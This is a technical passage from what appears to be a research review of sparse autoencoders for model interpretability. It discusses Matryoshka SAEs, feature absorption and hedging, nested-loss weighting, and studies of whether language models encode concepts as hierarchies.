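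The match between latents and biological ranks is probably imperfect. The biggest visual differences between photographs, which matter most to a reconstruction loss, need not follow biological rank. Birds, for instance, look much alike compared with other animals, but they form a class, which ranks well below a kingdom. A general latent that fires on many animals but most strongly on one kind can also look specific when judged by its 16 strongest images.

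The test checks whether later groups are more specific, but not whether a latent for owls has a parent latent for birds that also fires on owls. One could check this with the species labels by matching each latent to the branch of the tree it detects best, then counting how often a parent latent doesn't fire on members of its own branch.

### The two kinds of nesting compared

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) directly examined relationships between latents. They trained six SAE designs on CLIP, on DINOv2 and on the image representations inside Gemma-4 E2B, a Google language model that accepts pictures. Every SAE had about 6,144 latents, with 64 active at test time, which makes the comparison fairer than the one by Zaigrajew and colleagues.

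Most of these SAEs do not specify which latents are parents and children, so Grandien and colleagues identified them afterwards with a method from *CFM* (2026), which trained a prefix-nested SAE with 8,192 latents on CLIP's vectors for image patches. The method links a parent to a child if the parent is active on nearly all of the child's firings, weighted by their strength. Suppose a "tennis racket" latent fires at 3 on three images and at 1 on a fourth, and the "tennis" latent is active on only the first three. The parent then covers 9 of the child's 10 units of activation, or 90%, which was the threshold for a link. Grandien and colleagues then removed small isolated groups, latents with implausibly many children, and redundant links.

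| | TopK | Nested prefixes | Nested $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVU on CLIP | 0.110 | 0.107 | 0.112 |
| FVU on DINOv2 | 0.203 | 0.222 | 0.232 |
| FVU on Gemma-4 | 0.192 | 0.215 | 0.205 |
| Latents in the CLIP hierarchy | 2,120 | 1,012 | 3,341 |
| CLIP latents with children | 225 | 99 | 1,372 |
| CLIP latents at the third level or deeper | 80 | 2 | 1,147 |

With 64 active latents, nesting by $k$ reconstructed no better than plain TopK, but it produced by far the largest and deepest hierarchy. When a parent was active, at least one of its children was also active more often. Prefix nesting produced mostly abstract latents, and its children were not more specific than their parents beyond what chance would predict. Grandien and colleagues measured specificity with the monosemanticity score, which Pach and colleagues treat as a sign of quality.

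This result is surprising because nesting by $k$ rewards absorption in the two-feature example. It may be due to the larger levels, which let hundreds or thousands of latents fire, so silencing a parent brings little benefit. The training setup may also have favoured nesting by $k$. Grandien and colleagues trained the TopK and prefix-nested SAEs without the loss term that revives dead latents, which could have shrunk their hierarchies, whereas nesting by $k$ had few dead latents in the experiments by Zaigrajew and colleagues.

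Two designs with other kinds of structure did worse on this test. H-SAE gives each parent latent its own small set of children and guarantees that parents and children fire together, but its parents were usually more specific than their children or had no clear meaning. An SAE that uses matching pursuit, the step-by-step method of *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), had the lowest error on all three models but yielded no hierarchy on CLIP. Matching pursuit chooses each latent to explain what earlier ones missed, so similar latents may rarely fire together, and the linking method depends on such overlaps.

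Even when a parent and child fired together, the parent tended to be weaker when the child fired strongly. This held in all the designs, including both Matryoshka SAEs, although one would expect strong evidence for "tennis racket" to come with strong evidence for "tennis". Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, and it resembles the partial absorption that Chanin and colleagues had produced on artificial data. A score based only on whether the parent is active would miss it.

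The deepest hierarchies also become less meaningful at lower levels. In the SAE nested by $k$, children of the top-level latents were clearly more specific than their parents, but the levels below differed little in specificity. Grandien and colleagues checked their structural measures against the ImageNet class tree, but they ranked the SAEs using label-free measures, which they acknowledge cannot show whether a hierarchy makes sense to people.

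One of their examples shows why a mismatch with a labelled tree is hard to interpret. In an SAE trained on CLIP, a latent for "pool" had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. No taxonomy of objects would group these, but CLIP may well represent them similarly, because it learned from captions in which swimming pools and pool tables share a word. If so, an SAE that represented CLIP accurately would disagree with the taxonomy.

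## Distorted early latents and feature hedging, 2025

Matryoshka SAEs rely on the assumption that a small SAE, with no room for specific concepts, will learn the general ones cleanly. David Chanin, commenting as chanind on Nabeshima's December 2024 post, reported that this fails even for an SAE with a single latent. In *Feature Hedging* (2025), Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named the distortion, measured it in SAEs trained on language models, and proposed a change to the Matryoshka loss to reduce it.

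### The exchange between Chanin and Nabeshima

In Nabeshima's toy tree, the latents for parent features leaned slightly towards their children's directions, and the latents for child features leaned slightly away from their siblings' directions. Nabeshima suspected that the short prefixes caused this. A prefix that contains the parent latent but not the child latents has a large error whenever a child feature is present, and the parent latent can lower that error by representing every child a little. When the child latents are available, each has to cancel what the parent latent wrongly adds for its siblings.

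Chanin simplified the tree to one parent and two children, and trained a Matryoshka SAE with prefixes of one and three latents, which showed the same pattern. He then trained an ordinary SAE with only one latent on the same data, expecting it to learn the parent. Instead it learned the parent plus weaker amounts of both children, as the first latent of the Matryoshka SAE had. The nesting therefore worked as intended, but it reproduced an error that a small SAE makes on its own. Chanin added that his toy features fired more often than many features in a real language model might, which could exaggerate the problem.

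Nabeshima replied that the lean might not be a mistake. Suppose two children never occur together, and each is present in 40% of the parent's occurrences. The activations then form three clusters (the parent alone, and the parent with each child), with cosine similarities between 0.5 and 0.71. A dictionary could reasonably have one latent for each cluster and another that fires on any of them, which would include some of the children's directions. The best single direction gives each child about 43% of the parent's weight, close to the plain average of the clusters.

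Chanin accepted this description of the geometry but thought an SAE should learn the true features wherever researchers know them. If SAEs couldn't handle simple examples without superposition, he would have little faith in their results on language models. Nabeshima thought nobody had a good answer for how SAEs should behave in such cases.

How much the lean matters depends partly on how the latent is used. In a strict hierarchy, a child never occurs without its parent, so a parent latent that leans towards the child still fires on exactly the right inputs and remains a good detector. But steering with an "animal" latent that leans towards dogs also adds some "dog" to the activation.

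### Why the best single direction leans

The two-feature example from the discussion of absorption, with the parent in 25% of inputs and its child in 5%, is enough to work out the size of the effect. A single latent that points exactly at the parent leaves an average squared error of 0.05. The best direction is the one along which the activations have the largest average squared length, which is the top eigenvector of the second-moment matrix

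$$\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}\mathbf{x}^\top] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries are the frequencies of the parent and the child, and the other two are the frequency with which they occur together. If $\theta$ is the angle of the latent's direction, measured from the parent towards the child, the best angle satisfies

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2 \times 0.05}{0.25 - 0.05} = 0.5$$

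so $\theta$ is about 13 degrees. The direction is roughly $0.97\,\mathbf{p} + 0.23\,\mathbf{c}$, and the child's weight is just under a quarter of the parent's.

| Input | Share of inputs | Squared error, clean parent | Squared error, best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent only | 0.20 | 0 | 0.053 |
| Parent and child | 0.05 | 1 | 0.553 |
| Average | | 0.050 | 0.038 |

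Leaning adds a small error on the common inputs and nearly halves a large error on the rare inputs. Because the loss squares errors, the reduction outweighs the increase. For a small lean, the reduction grows in proportion to the angle and the increase in proportion to its square, so some lean always lowers the loss unless the child never occurs. The leaning latent also fires more strongly when the child is present, at 1.20 instead of 0.97, as parent latents did in Nabeshima's toy tree.

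When Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on these two features, the child's weight was about a quarter of the parent's in both the encoder and the decoder. Raising the sparsity penalty did not help, because the child never occurs without the parent, so including some of the child's direction doesn't make the latent fire more often.

The "parent" latent tilts further toward the child feature as the child becomes more common. In another example, the parent occurs alone in 10% of inputs and with the child in 30%. The best angle is then about 40 degrees from the parent feature, so the latent points almost midway between the two features.

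### Correlation without a hierarchy

Hedging does not require one feature to be a special case of another. Chanin and colleagues ran the one-latent experiment with four relationships between a main feature, present in 25% of inputs, and a second feature with no latent of its own:

| Relationship | Second feature's frequency when the main one is present | Frequency when it is absent | What the latent learned |
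|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | The main feature alone |
| Hierarchical | 20% | 0% | A lean towards the second feature |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | A lean towards it, unless the sparsity penalty was high |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | A lean away from it |

The difference between the two frequencies predicts which way the latent leans. The SAE's decoder bias, a constant vector, can supply the amount of the second feature that is usual when the main one is absent, which leaves the latent to supply the difference. For independent features, the difference is zero. In that experiment, the decoder bias learned the second feature at a strength of 0.2, equal to the feature's frequency, although the data had no constant part. Chanin and colleagues describe the bias as a latent that is always on, and so a parent of every feature.

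A sparsity penalty can remove this distortion only when the features are positively correlated. In that case, a latent that contains a component of the second feature also fires when that feature occurs alone, and those extra firings increase the penalty. An L1 coefficient of 0.1 removed the distortion, but 0.001 did not. A latent that contains a negative component of the second feature fires no more often than an undistorted latent, so the penalty does not correct it.

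With two latents, the SAE learned both correlated pairs correctly, even at the lower penalty, so the distortion in both cases came from having too few latents. SAEs trained on language models almost certainly have the same problem, since even very wide ones miss features, and most features probably correlate with some others. Chanin and colleagues therefore expect hedging in nearly every latent. They suspect it helps explain why SAEs often do worse than simple linear probes, though they do not test that explanation directly.

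### How hedging differs from absorption

Both faults blur a parent feature and its child, but they have different causes and respond to dictionary size in opposite ways:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure to use few latents | Squared reconstruction error |
| Latents available | One for each feature | One for only one of the features |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |
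| Relationship needed | Hierarchy | Any correlation |
| Parent latent's encoder | Leans away from the child | Leans towards the child |
| Parent latent's decoder | Clean | Leans towards the child |

In the two-feature example, a hedging latent's encoder and decoder are both roughly $\mathbf{p} + 0.24\,\mathbf{c}$, while the absorbed parent latent's encoder points along $\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{c}$.

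Making an SAE narrower reduces absorption but increases hedging. The short prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow SAEs, and Chanin and colleagues conclude that nesting has the same effect.

### Measuring hedging in a language model

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers cannot measure the lean directly. Chanin and colleagues looked instead at what happens when an SAE gets more latents. If an existing latent includes part of a feature that has no latent, and a new latent then takes over that feature, the existing latent should lose the part. Their measure, the hedging degree, works as follows:

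1. Train an SAE with $L$ latents on 250 million tokens and make two copies.
2. Add 64 new latents to one copy, and train both copies on the same further 250 million tokens.
3. For each original latent $i$, subtract its decoder direction in the unextended copy from its direction in the extended one. Call the difference $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$.
4. Measure how much of $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$ lies in the space that the 64 new directions span, and subtract the amount that lies in the space of 64 random directions.
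5. Average over the original latents.

$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\|\text{Proj}_{\text{new}}(\boldsymbol{\delta}_i)\| - \|\text{Proj}_{\text{rand}}(\boldsymbol{\delta}_i)\|\Big)$$

The subtraction matters because a purely random change would have about a sixth of its length within any 64 of the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's activations. The measure uses decoder directions because absorption changes the parent latent's encoder but not its decoder.

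On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents, the hedging degree fell as the dictionaries grew but never reached zero. It was far higher at 4,096 latents and below than at larger sizes. The choice of layer made little difference. A very low L0 seemed to increase hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, though much less than a narrow dictionary did. BatchTopK SAEs also appeared to hedge more than those with an L1 penalty, perhaps because the penalty partly discourages latents from mixing in positively correlated features.

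The score may also fall with width because the added latents make up a smaller share of a larger dictionary. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half, but one of 65,536 by only about a tenth of a percent. Most of the latents averaged in the large dictionary may be unrelated to the 64 new features, so the score would fall even if each latent hedged as much as before. The random baseline may also be too low, because new latents tend to point in the directions where activations vary most, and ordinary drift in the old latents could well point there too.

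In one example, the researchers added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and the new latent fired on CSS stylesheets included in web pages. The existing latent that lost the largest component of the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used to link stylesheets and other files. This looks like a parent latent losing part of a child, which is the kind of change the score is meant to capture.

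The measurements cover only ordinary L1 and BatchTopK SAEs, so the claim that Matryoshka SAEs hedge more on language models is inferred from the toy results and the trend with width. The inference is reasonable, since Bussmann and colleagues used a first prefix of 2,048 latents, within the range where ordinary SAEs had high hedging scores.

### A weight for each level

Chanin and colleagues' remedy gives the loss of each prefix its own weight $\beta_m$:

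$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m\left(\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{S}_m\right) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}_m$ is the sparsity penalty on the first $m$ latents, which is zero for BatchTopK. The loss is the standard Matryoshka loss when every weight is 1, and the loss of an ordinary SAE when every weight is 0 except the one for the full dictionary.

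In the two-feature example, let the one-latent prefix have weight $\beta$ and the full dictionary weight 1. If the parent latent leans, it adds a little of the child's direction even when the child is absent, and the child latent can't remove it because latents never fire negatively. The error of the full dictionary therefore limits the lean. Without a sparsity penalty, and with both latents firing when both features are present, the best angle satisfies

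$$\tan 2\theta = 0.5 \times \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}$$

At a weight of 1, the child's share of the parent latent is about 12% as large as the parent's, half the figure for a one-latent SAE. At a weight of 0.25, it is 5%. But the lower weight also penalizes absorption less, since the extra error from a parent latent that does not activate when the child is present falls from 0.05 to about 0.0125.

This calculation also explains why child latents leaned very slightly away from their parents, which Nabeshima's explanation had left open. When both features are present, the leaning parent latent fires too strongly and adds too much of its own feature, so the child latent has to subtract the excess.

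Chanin and colleagues hoped that hedging and absorption might cancel at the right weight, because hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some. They tested this using a four-latent SAE with a one-latent prefix, on a parent present in 25% of inputs and three children, each present in 15% of the inputs containing the parent. The parent latent showed absorption at a weight of 0, and hedging when trained only on the prefix's own error, which is equivalent to an infinite weight. At 0.25 the SAE was nearly perfect. However, training started from the correct solution, so the experiment shows that a weight of 0.25 roughly preserves that solution but doesn't show whether training would find it.

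### The Gemma experiment

The same researchers trained balanced SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40 and 500 million tokens. The prefixes had 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The longest prefix, which is the full dictionary, had a weight of 1, and each shorter prefix had the next longer one's weight times a fixed multiplier. A multiplier of 0.75 gives weights of about 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1, so a latent in the first group counts about three times as much as one in the last. With equal weights, it would count five times as much.

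They trained ten SAEs with different random seeds for each multiplier. A multiplier around 0.75 beat both the standard Matryoshka SAE and the ordinary SAE on targeted probe perturbation (TPP), feature splitting and sparse probing, and it scored well on absorption. They also built a probing test from parts of speech, such as determiners and plural nouns, because such general concepts should appear in the first levels and be most affected by both faults.

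On spurious correlation removal (SCR), higher multipliers did better. Chanin and colleagues could not fully explain this, since SCR and TPP are supposed to measure the same thing. One possible reason is that neither test reliably tracks an SAE's quality, as Chanin's 2026 audit found. That finding also weakens the TPP result in favour of balancing. The sparse probing result is better evidence, and the ten seeds per setting help because differences between single runs on that test are often noise.

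These findings seem to conflict with the ablation by Bussmann and colleagues, in which lower weights for short prefixes improved downstream loss but worsened absorption and SCR. Both groups found that SCR fell when short prefixes counted for less, but Bussmann and colleagues reduced the weights more steeply. They weighted each prefix by the share of the dictionary it added, which roughly halves the weight at each step towards the shortest prefix. This corresponds to a multiplier of about 0.5, while 0.75 did best in the later sweep. The later SAEs also began with a prefix of only 128 latents, which probably hedges more than one of 2,048 and so benefits more from a lower weight.

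### Why one weight cannot suit every feature

The toy example balanced well because its three children were equally common. Chanin and colleagues repeated it with children that appeared in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's occurrences. The best weight was about 0.17, but the parent latent still hedged slightly towards the most common child, and the rarest child slightly absorbed the parent.

By the two-feature formula, a one-latent SAE would give a child about 2% of the parent's weight if the child is present in 2% of the parent's occurrences, and about 62% if it is present in 50%. A parent feature such as "noun" has thousands of children with very different frequencies, and they all share the same prefix weights. Chanin and colleagues suggested learning a separate weight for each latent but did not try it.

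### Changing the reconstruction error

Another approach is to change the squared error that causes hedging. An earlier forum post, *Feature hedging*, proposed "snap loss", which starts training with squared error and later switches to the unsquared length of the error. In the two-feature example, a one-latent SAE has an average unsquared error of 0.05 when it points at the clean parent and 0.083 when it leans. Without squaring, small errors on common inputs count for much more, so leaning no longer lowers the loss. Squared error comes first because the unsquared version can have several local minima, and training might settle in the wrong one.

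Snap loss recovered the main feature exactly in the one-latent examples, including those with positive and negative correlations. It also removed most of the hedging from a Matryoshka SAE on the toy tree. But it failed when the correlated features had frequencies of 15% instead of 10%, and when a parent always occurred with at least one of its 14 children. Many real concepts may be like that parent, since an animal in a text is usually a particular kind of animal.

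The post compared Matryoshka SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B with squared, unsquared and snap loss, using five seeds each, and found no distinguishable difference on any benchmark. It interpreted this to mean that hedging in real models is either too large for snap loss to fix or too small to notice. The later paper proposed balanced weights instead.

### Later tests

On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's large artificial dataset, stronger correlations between features raised the variance explained by SAEs but slightly lowered their F1 score for detecting the true features. Hedging would produce this combination, because a latent that mixes correlated features reconstructs more but detects less precisely. The SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as the data had features, which makes hedging likely. Matryoshka SAEs still matched the true features best, which suggests that on data with strong hierarchies,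 the gain from reducing absorption outweighs the added distortion.

Setting L0 too low has a similar effect. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs with 25 latents on artificial data with 50 correlated features. The latents were cleanest when L0 was near 7.6, which the paper treats as correct for that width, and mixed correlated features more when L0 was higher or lower. Even at the correct L0 they were imperfect, because the dictionary was too narrow. The correct L0 depends on width because a narrow SAE can't track as many features as a wide one. This may be a further difficulty for Matryoshka SAEs, whose prefixes share one budget of active latents but may each need their own. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a forum post on the same problem, tried a remedy much like the balanced loss, combining a loss at a low L0 with one at a high L0. With a suitable balance between the two, the SAE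 recovered the true features of a toy model.

Theoretical work has also had to allow for hedging. *HiPACE* (2026) analyses a Matryoshka loss with a weight for each level, on artificial data in which a parent direction appears with smaller child-specific directions. The argument holds only if the first latent points in the parent direction. The loss alone doesn't guarantee this, so the paper adds an assumption, such as that the data are suitably centred or symmetric.

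## Whether language models organise concepts in hierarchies, 2024 to 2026

A Matryoshka SAE works as intended only if the language model's general features occur more often than its specific ones, account for more of the variance, and stay active when a specific one is present. A parent concept is never rarer than its child, because it applies whenever the child does. Whether the other two conditions hold is an empirical question. For example, if a model represented "Lily" without also representing "female", a "female words" latent that did not activate on "Lily" would be correct.

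The claim that concepts form a tree, in which each has only one parent, is stronger than the claim that some concepts are special cases of others, and the nested loss doesn't depend on it. "Queen" is a special case of both "woman" and "monarch", and a nested dictionary can represent all three if the latents for "woman" and "monarch" first appear in an earlier prefix than the latent for "queen".

### Concepts as vectors

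Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the last step of a language model, where it predicts the next word. The model's final state is a vector $\boldsymbol{\ell}$, and each word $y$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $\mathbf{g}(y)$. The log-probability of a word is $\boldsymbol{\ell} \cdot \mathbf{g}(y)$ plus a constant that is the same for every word. Adding a vector $\mathbf{v}$ to the state therefore changes the log-odds of word $y_1$ against word $y_0$ by

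$$\mathbf{v} \cdot \left(\mathbf{g}(y_1) - \mathbf{g}(y_0)\right)$$

"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" (2024) defines a concept by the set of words that belong to it, so "mammal" is a child of "animal" if every mammal word is also an animal word. Adding the vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without making mammals more likely relative to birds. This requires every animal word, such as "cat" or "dog", to have the same dot product with the "animal" vector. With a suitable choice of origin, the dot product is zero for all other words. The shared value also gives the concept vector a natural length, so concept vectors can be added and subtracted.

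Park and colleagues proved that, if such vectors exist, the parent's vector is perpendicular to the difference between child and parent:

$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}} \perp \boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{mammal}} - \boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}}$$

A child's vector is therefore the parent's vector plus a part perpendicular to it. In a made-up example with three dimensions, "animal" could be $(3, 0, 0)$, "mammal" $(3, 2, 0)$ and "bird" $(3, 0, 2)$. The vectors for "mammal" and "bird" have a cosine similarity of 0.69 because they share the animal part, but the difference between them is perpendicular to "animal". The vectors for the values of a category form the corners of a polytope, such as a triangle for three kinds of animal or a tetrahedron for four.

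The two-feature example of absorption has the same geometry, with activations $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$. Park and colleagues warn that an SAE may struggle to separate "animal", "mammal" and "bird" because their vectors are closely aligned, and suggest using the parent's vector and the differences between the children's vectors and the parent's instead. A "mammal" latent that has absorbed its parent has the full "mammal" vector as its decoder direction, while one that fires alongside its parent has only the difference. Both dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations, so this geometry doesn't prevent absorption unless training adds a further constraint.

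### The WordNet test

WordNet is a database that groups English words by meaning and links each group to more general ones. Park and colleagues took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from it, each with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma 2B. This model is older than Gemma 2 2B, which most of the SAE experiments used. Repeating the noun tests on LLaMA-3 8B gave largely similar results.

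They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and checked whether the other 30% scored as members, on a scale where 1 is full membership. The held-out words scored close to 1 on average and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0, so the result depends on what the words mean.

They also added the difference between two parent concepts to the model's final state and measured the average change in log-odds between words:

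| Direction added | Change between the two parents | Change between two children of the second parent |
|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 | −0.06 (mammal to reptile) |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 | 0.38 (crystal to food) |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 | −0.15 (athlete to player) |

The changes between children are small on average, but their standard deviations are between 1.1 and 1.5, so the odds of a particular mammal against a particular reptile could easily change threefold. The vectors in this test were also computed from all of each concept's words, including the ones tested.

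To test their main prediction, Park and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors. It was close to 0 for both nouns and verbs.

### Chance, shared words and the choice of inner product

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argued in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the perpendicular vectors and polytopes found in Gemma 2B were trivial, because random vectors with that many dimensions are already nearly perpendicular. Gemma 2B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, and two random vectors of that size typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. The researchers found the same structure in made-up categories of about 100 random objects each, and in random, untrained word vectors. "Joy" also came out perpendicular to "sadness", although one might expect opposites to point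 in opposite directions.

However, chance alone would not give a cosine similarity near 0 in the main test. If the child's vector were unrelated to the parent's and equally long, subtracting the parent's vector from it would leave a difference whose cosine similarity with the parent's vector was about −0.71. A value near 0 means that the child's vector contains a full copy of the parent's. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) make a related point about one of Park and colleagues' controls, which replaced the true parent with a random concept. The cosine similarity was then far from 0, as it would be for almost any unrelated vector.

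Overlapping word lists can produce the effect without any meaning. Suppose six words have perpendicular vectors of length one, and a parent category contains all six while its child contains three. If each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors, the dot product of child and parent is 1/6, and so is the dot product of the parent with itself. The difference is therefore perpendicular to the parent, whatever the words are. (Golechha and colleagues give a similar example with sums in place of averages, for which this relation fails.)

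One of the paper's authors replied in the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, an earlier version of the criticism, agreeing that the original experiments had too few baselines and describing new ones. In the most informative of these, the researchers drew a separate 70% sample of words for each concept, so the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. The cosine similarity stayed close to 0 with the real vectors, but with shuffled vectors it moved to about −0.2, roughly what unrelated word vectors would give if the parent had two to three times as many words as the child. Animal words that appear in only one of the two samples must therefore share a direction, which is good evidence that the overlap between parent and child reflects meaning.

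The author also said that the plot of "joy" left out the vector for joy itself. According to one critic, the paper's authors argued that some contexts make both "sad" and "joy" more likely, so the two need not be opposites.

The polytopes are weaker evidence, because almost any small set of vectors in 2,048 dimensions forms a polytope. A reader who drew words at random from Gemma's vocabulary also got polytopes, though they were smaller than the ones for animals.

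The perpendicular pattern also depends on how angles are measured. Before measuring, Park and colleagues "whitened" the word vectors, rescaling them to vary equally in every direction. When they only centred the vectors, the cosine similarities were no longer close to 0. Whitening leaves the model's predictions unchanged if the final state is transformed to match, but so does any other invertible transformation, so unchanged predictions are no reason to prefer whitening. Golechha and colleagues object that whitening pushes all word vectors towards being perpendicular, whether or not they are related.

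This limits what the result implies for SAEs, which normally minimise squared error on unwhitened activations. Most SAEs also read a middle layer, whereas the whitening method works only at the last one. A child latent's direction may therefore not be perpendicular to its parent's in the space where the SAE trains. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that representing features as directions doesn't by itself make different features nearly perpendicular, but that they must be if the vectors that represent and read out each feature also have lengths close to 1.

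### Hierarchy from word statistics

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, traced the geometry to how often words appear together. Words that are close in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text, after correcting for how common each word is, and this tendency falls roughly exponentially with distance in WordNet. For a small taxonomy of organisms, each extra step in the tree reduced their fitted measure to about 29% of its previous value.

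Word2vec, an older method of turning words into vectors, depends only on co-occurrence statistics. Nava and Wyart proved that if co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance in a regular binary tree, the main directions of variation separate the broad branches before the narrow ones. In a tree of organisms, for example, the first direction is roughly constant, the second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

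To test this, they sampled thousands of 15-word WordNet trees and compared the predicted components with those of real word vectors. The match was much closer than for shuffled words, both in word2vec and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B. It held for Gemma with or without whitening, so the coarse-to-fine ordering depends less on the choice of inner product than the perpendicular pattern does.

Vectors built from the fitted co-occurrence curve alone also approximately passed the test of Park and colleagues, with a cosine similarity close to 0 but not exactly 0, even without noise. Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry is real but need not come from a mechanism in the model for handling hierarchies. A nested dictionary needs broad distinctions to account for more variance than narrow ones, as they do here, but it doesn't need such a mechanism. However, a component that separates plants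 from animals is not the same as a latent for plants or a latent for animals.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) finds that hierarchical information occupies a small part of the activation space, with scores peaking at about 150 to 250 dimensions. The part that affects predictions differs between subjects such as locations and people, though its structure is similar across them. If so, an SAE would need separate general latents for each subject.

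### Several parents and independent attributes

A tree gives each concept only one parent, so it has to leave out a link for a dog, which is both a canine and a domestic animal. WordNet also has concepts with several parents. For these, Park and colleagues used only one parent, while Nava and Wyart kept the parent that gave the longest path from the top and dropped ambiguous words. Nabeshima's TinyStories trees likewise simplify a graph in which some latents had several parents.

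The perpendicular geometry doesn't require a tree. Let $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{c}$, $\mathbf{d}$ and $\mathbf{e}$ be perpendicular directions:

| Concept | Vector |
|---|---|
| Animal | $\mathbf{a}$ |
| Canine | $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{c}$ |
| Domestic animal | $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{d}$ |
| Dog | $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{c} + \mathbf{d} + \mathbf{e}$ |

The difference between "dog" and "canine" is $\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{e}$, which is perpendicular to "canine". The difference between "dog" and "domestic animal" is likewise perpendicular to "domestic animal". An SAE can represent a dog with one latent for each of the four directions, but a single latent for the whole "dog" vector would use three fewer active latents, so the pressure towards absorption is greater than with one parent. Some later SAEs built on this geometry give each child latent a single parent. Such an SAE would have to represent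 $\mathbf{d}$ somewhere other than in a shared "domestic" latent, at least within the branch containing "dog".

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that language models organise concepts in a lattice, where a concept can have several parents, and any two concepts have a closest shared generalisation and a closest shared special case. The paper computes these from a model's vectors for pairs of WordNet concepts. It recovers "predator" as the generalisation of "dog" and "wolf", and "avian" as the generalisation of "sparrow" and "robin".

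Independent attributes fit a tree even less well. In the earlier example of ten colours and ten shapes, neither attribute is more general than the other, and "red triangle" is a child of both "red" and "triangle". A tree would have to start with one attribute, say colour, and list every shape under each colour, which takes 110 entries instead of the 20 in two separate lists. The nested loss doesn't inherently favour either order, so the order would depend on which attribute removes more error.

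### Features that are not single directions

Lee and colleagues list several features that don't correspond to a single direction. Researchers have found days of the week and months arranged in circles in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, and numbers along a spiral in three other language models. These cases rule out the claim that every feature is a direction, though many may be.

Concepts arranged in a circle can also produce a false hierarchy. Suppose a model represents the seven days as evenly spaced points on a circle. In the plane of the circle, a latent pointing midway between Saturday and Sunday has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with each of them, but only 0.22 with Friday and Monday. With a moderate threshold, it would fire only on Saturday and Sunday and look like a "weekend" parent, even if the model had no separate weekend feature.

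Other relationships may have no linear representation. The survey reports that researchers found linear representations for pairs that often occur together, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. Another group found none in LLaMA 2 7B for the relation between parts and wholes, which is also a kind of hierarchy.

### Frequency and generality

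A parent feature can't be rarer than its own child, but it can be much rarer than a specific feature in another branch. As an earlier example showed, it can also remove less error than its own child. Here are four made-up features with perpendicular directions:

| Feature | Tokens per million | Strength | Squared error removed per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| London (a city) | 100 | 3 | 900 |
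| Mollusc | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Octopus (a mollusc) | 12 | 3 | 108 |

Ordering latents by generality would put "city" and "mollusc" first. Ordering by frequency puts "London" ahead of "mollusc", and ordering by error removed also puts "octopus" ahead of "mollusc". The nested loss encourages absorption when "octopus" comes before "mollusc". By a rule of thumb from Templeton and colleagues, a concept that accounts for slightly under 50 tokens per million has an even chance of having a latent in a dictionary with 20,000 working latents. Such a dictionary would probably have a latent for "London" but not for "mollusc".

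The WordNet experiments can't show how common such cases are in a language model. Park and colleagues weighted every word equally, and Nava and Wyart corrected for word frequency. An SAE, however, trains on ordinary text, where some words appear far more often than others.

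## Expert sub-dictionaries and matching pursuit, 2025

A nested loss encourages general latents to come first but doesn't guarantee it, and a Matryoshka SAE doesn't record which latents are children of which. Two designs from June 2025 don't rely on the order of the dictionary. One gives each general latent its own small dictionary, which runs only when that latent is active. The other keeps a single dictionary but picks the active latents one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones left unexplained.

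### A small SAE for each general latent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) introduced the first design, the hierarchical SAE (H-SAE), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the WordNet study of Gemma 2B, and the H-SAE copies the geometry found in that study, where a child concept's vector is its parent's vector plus a separate part.

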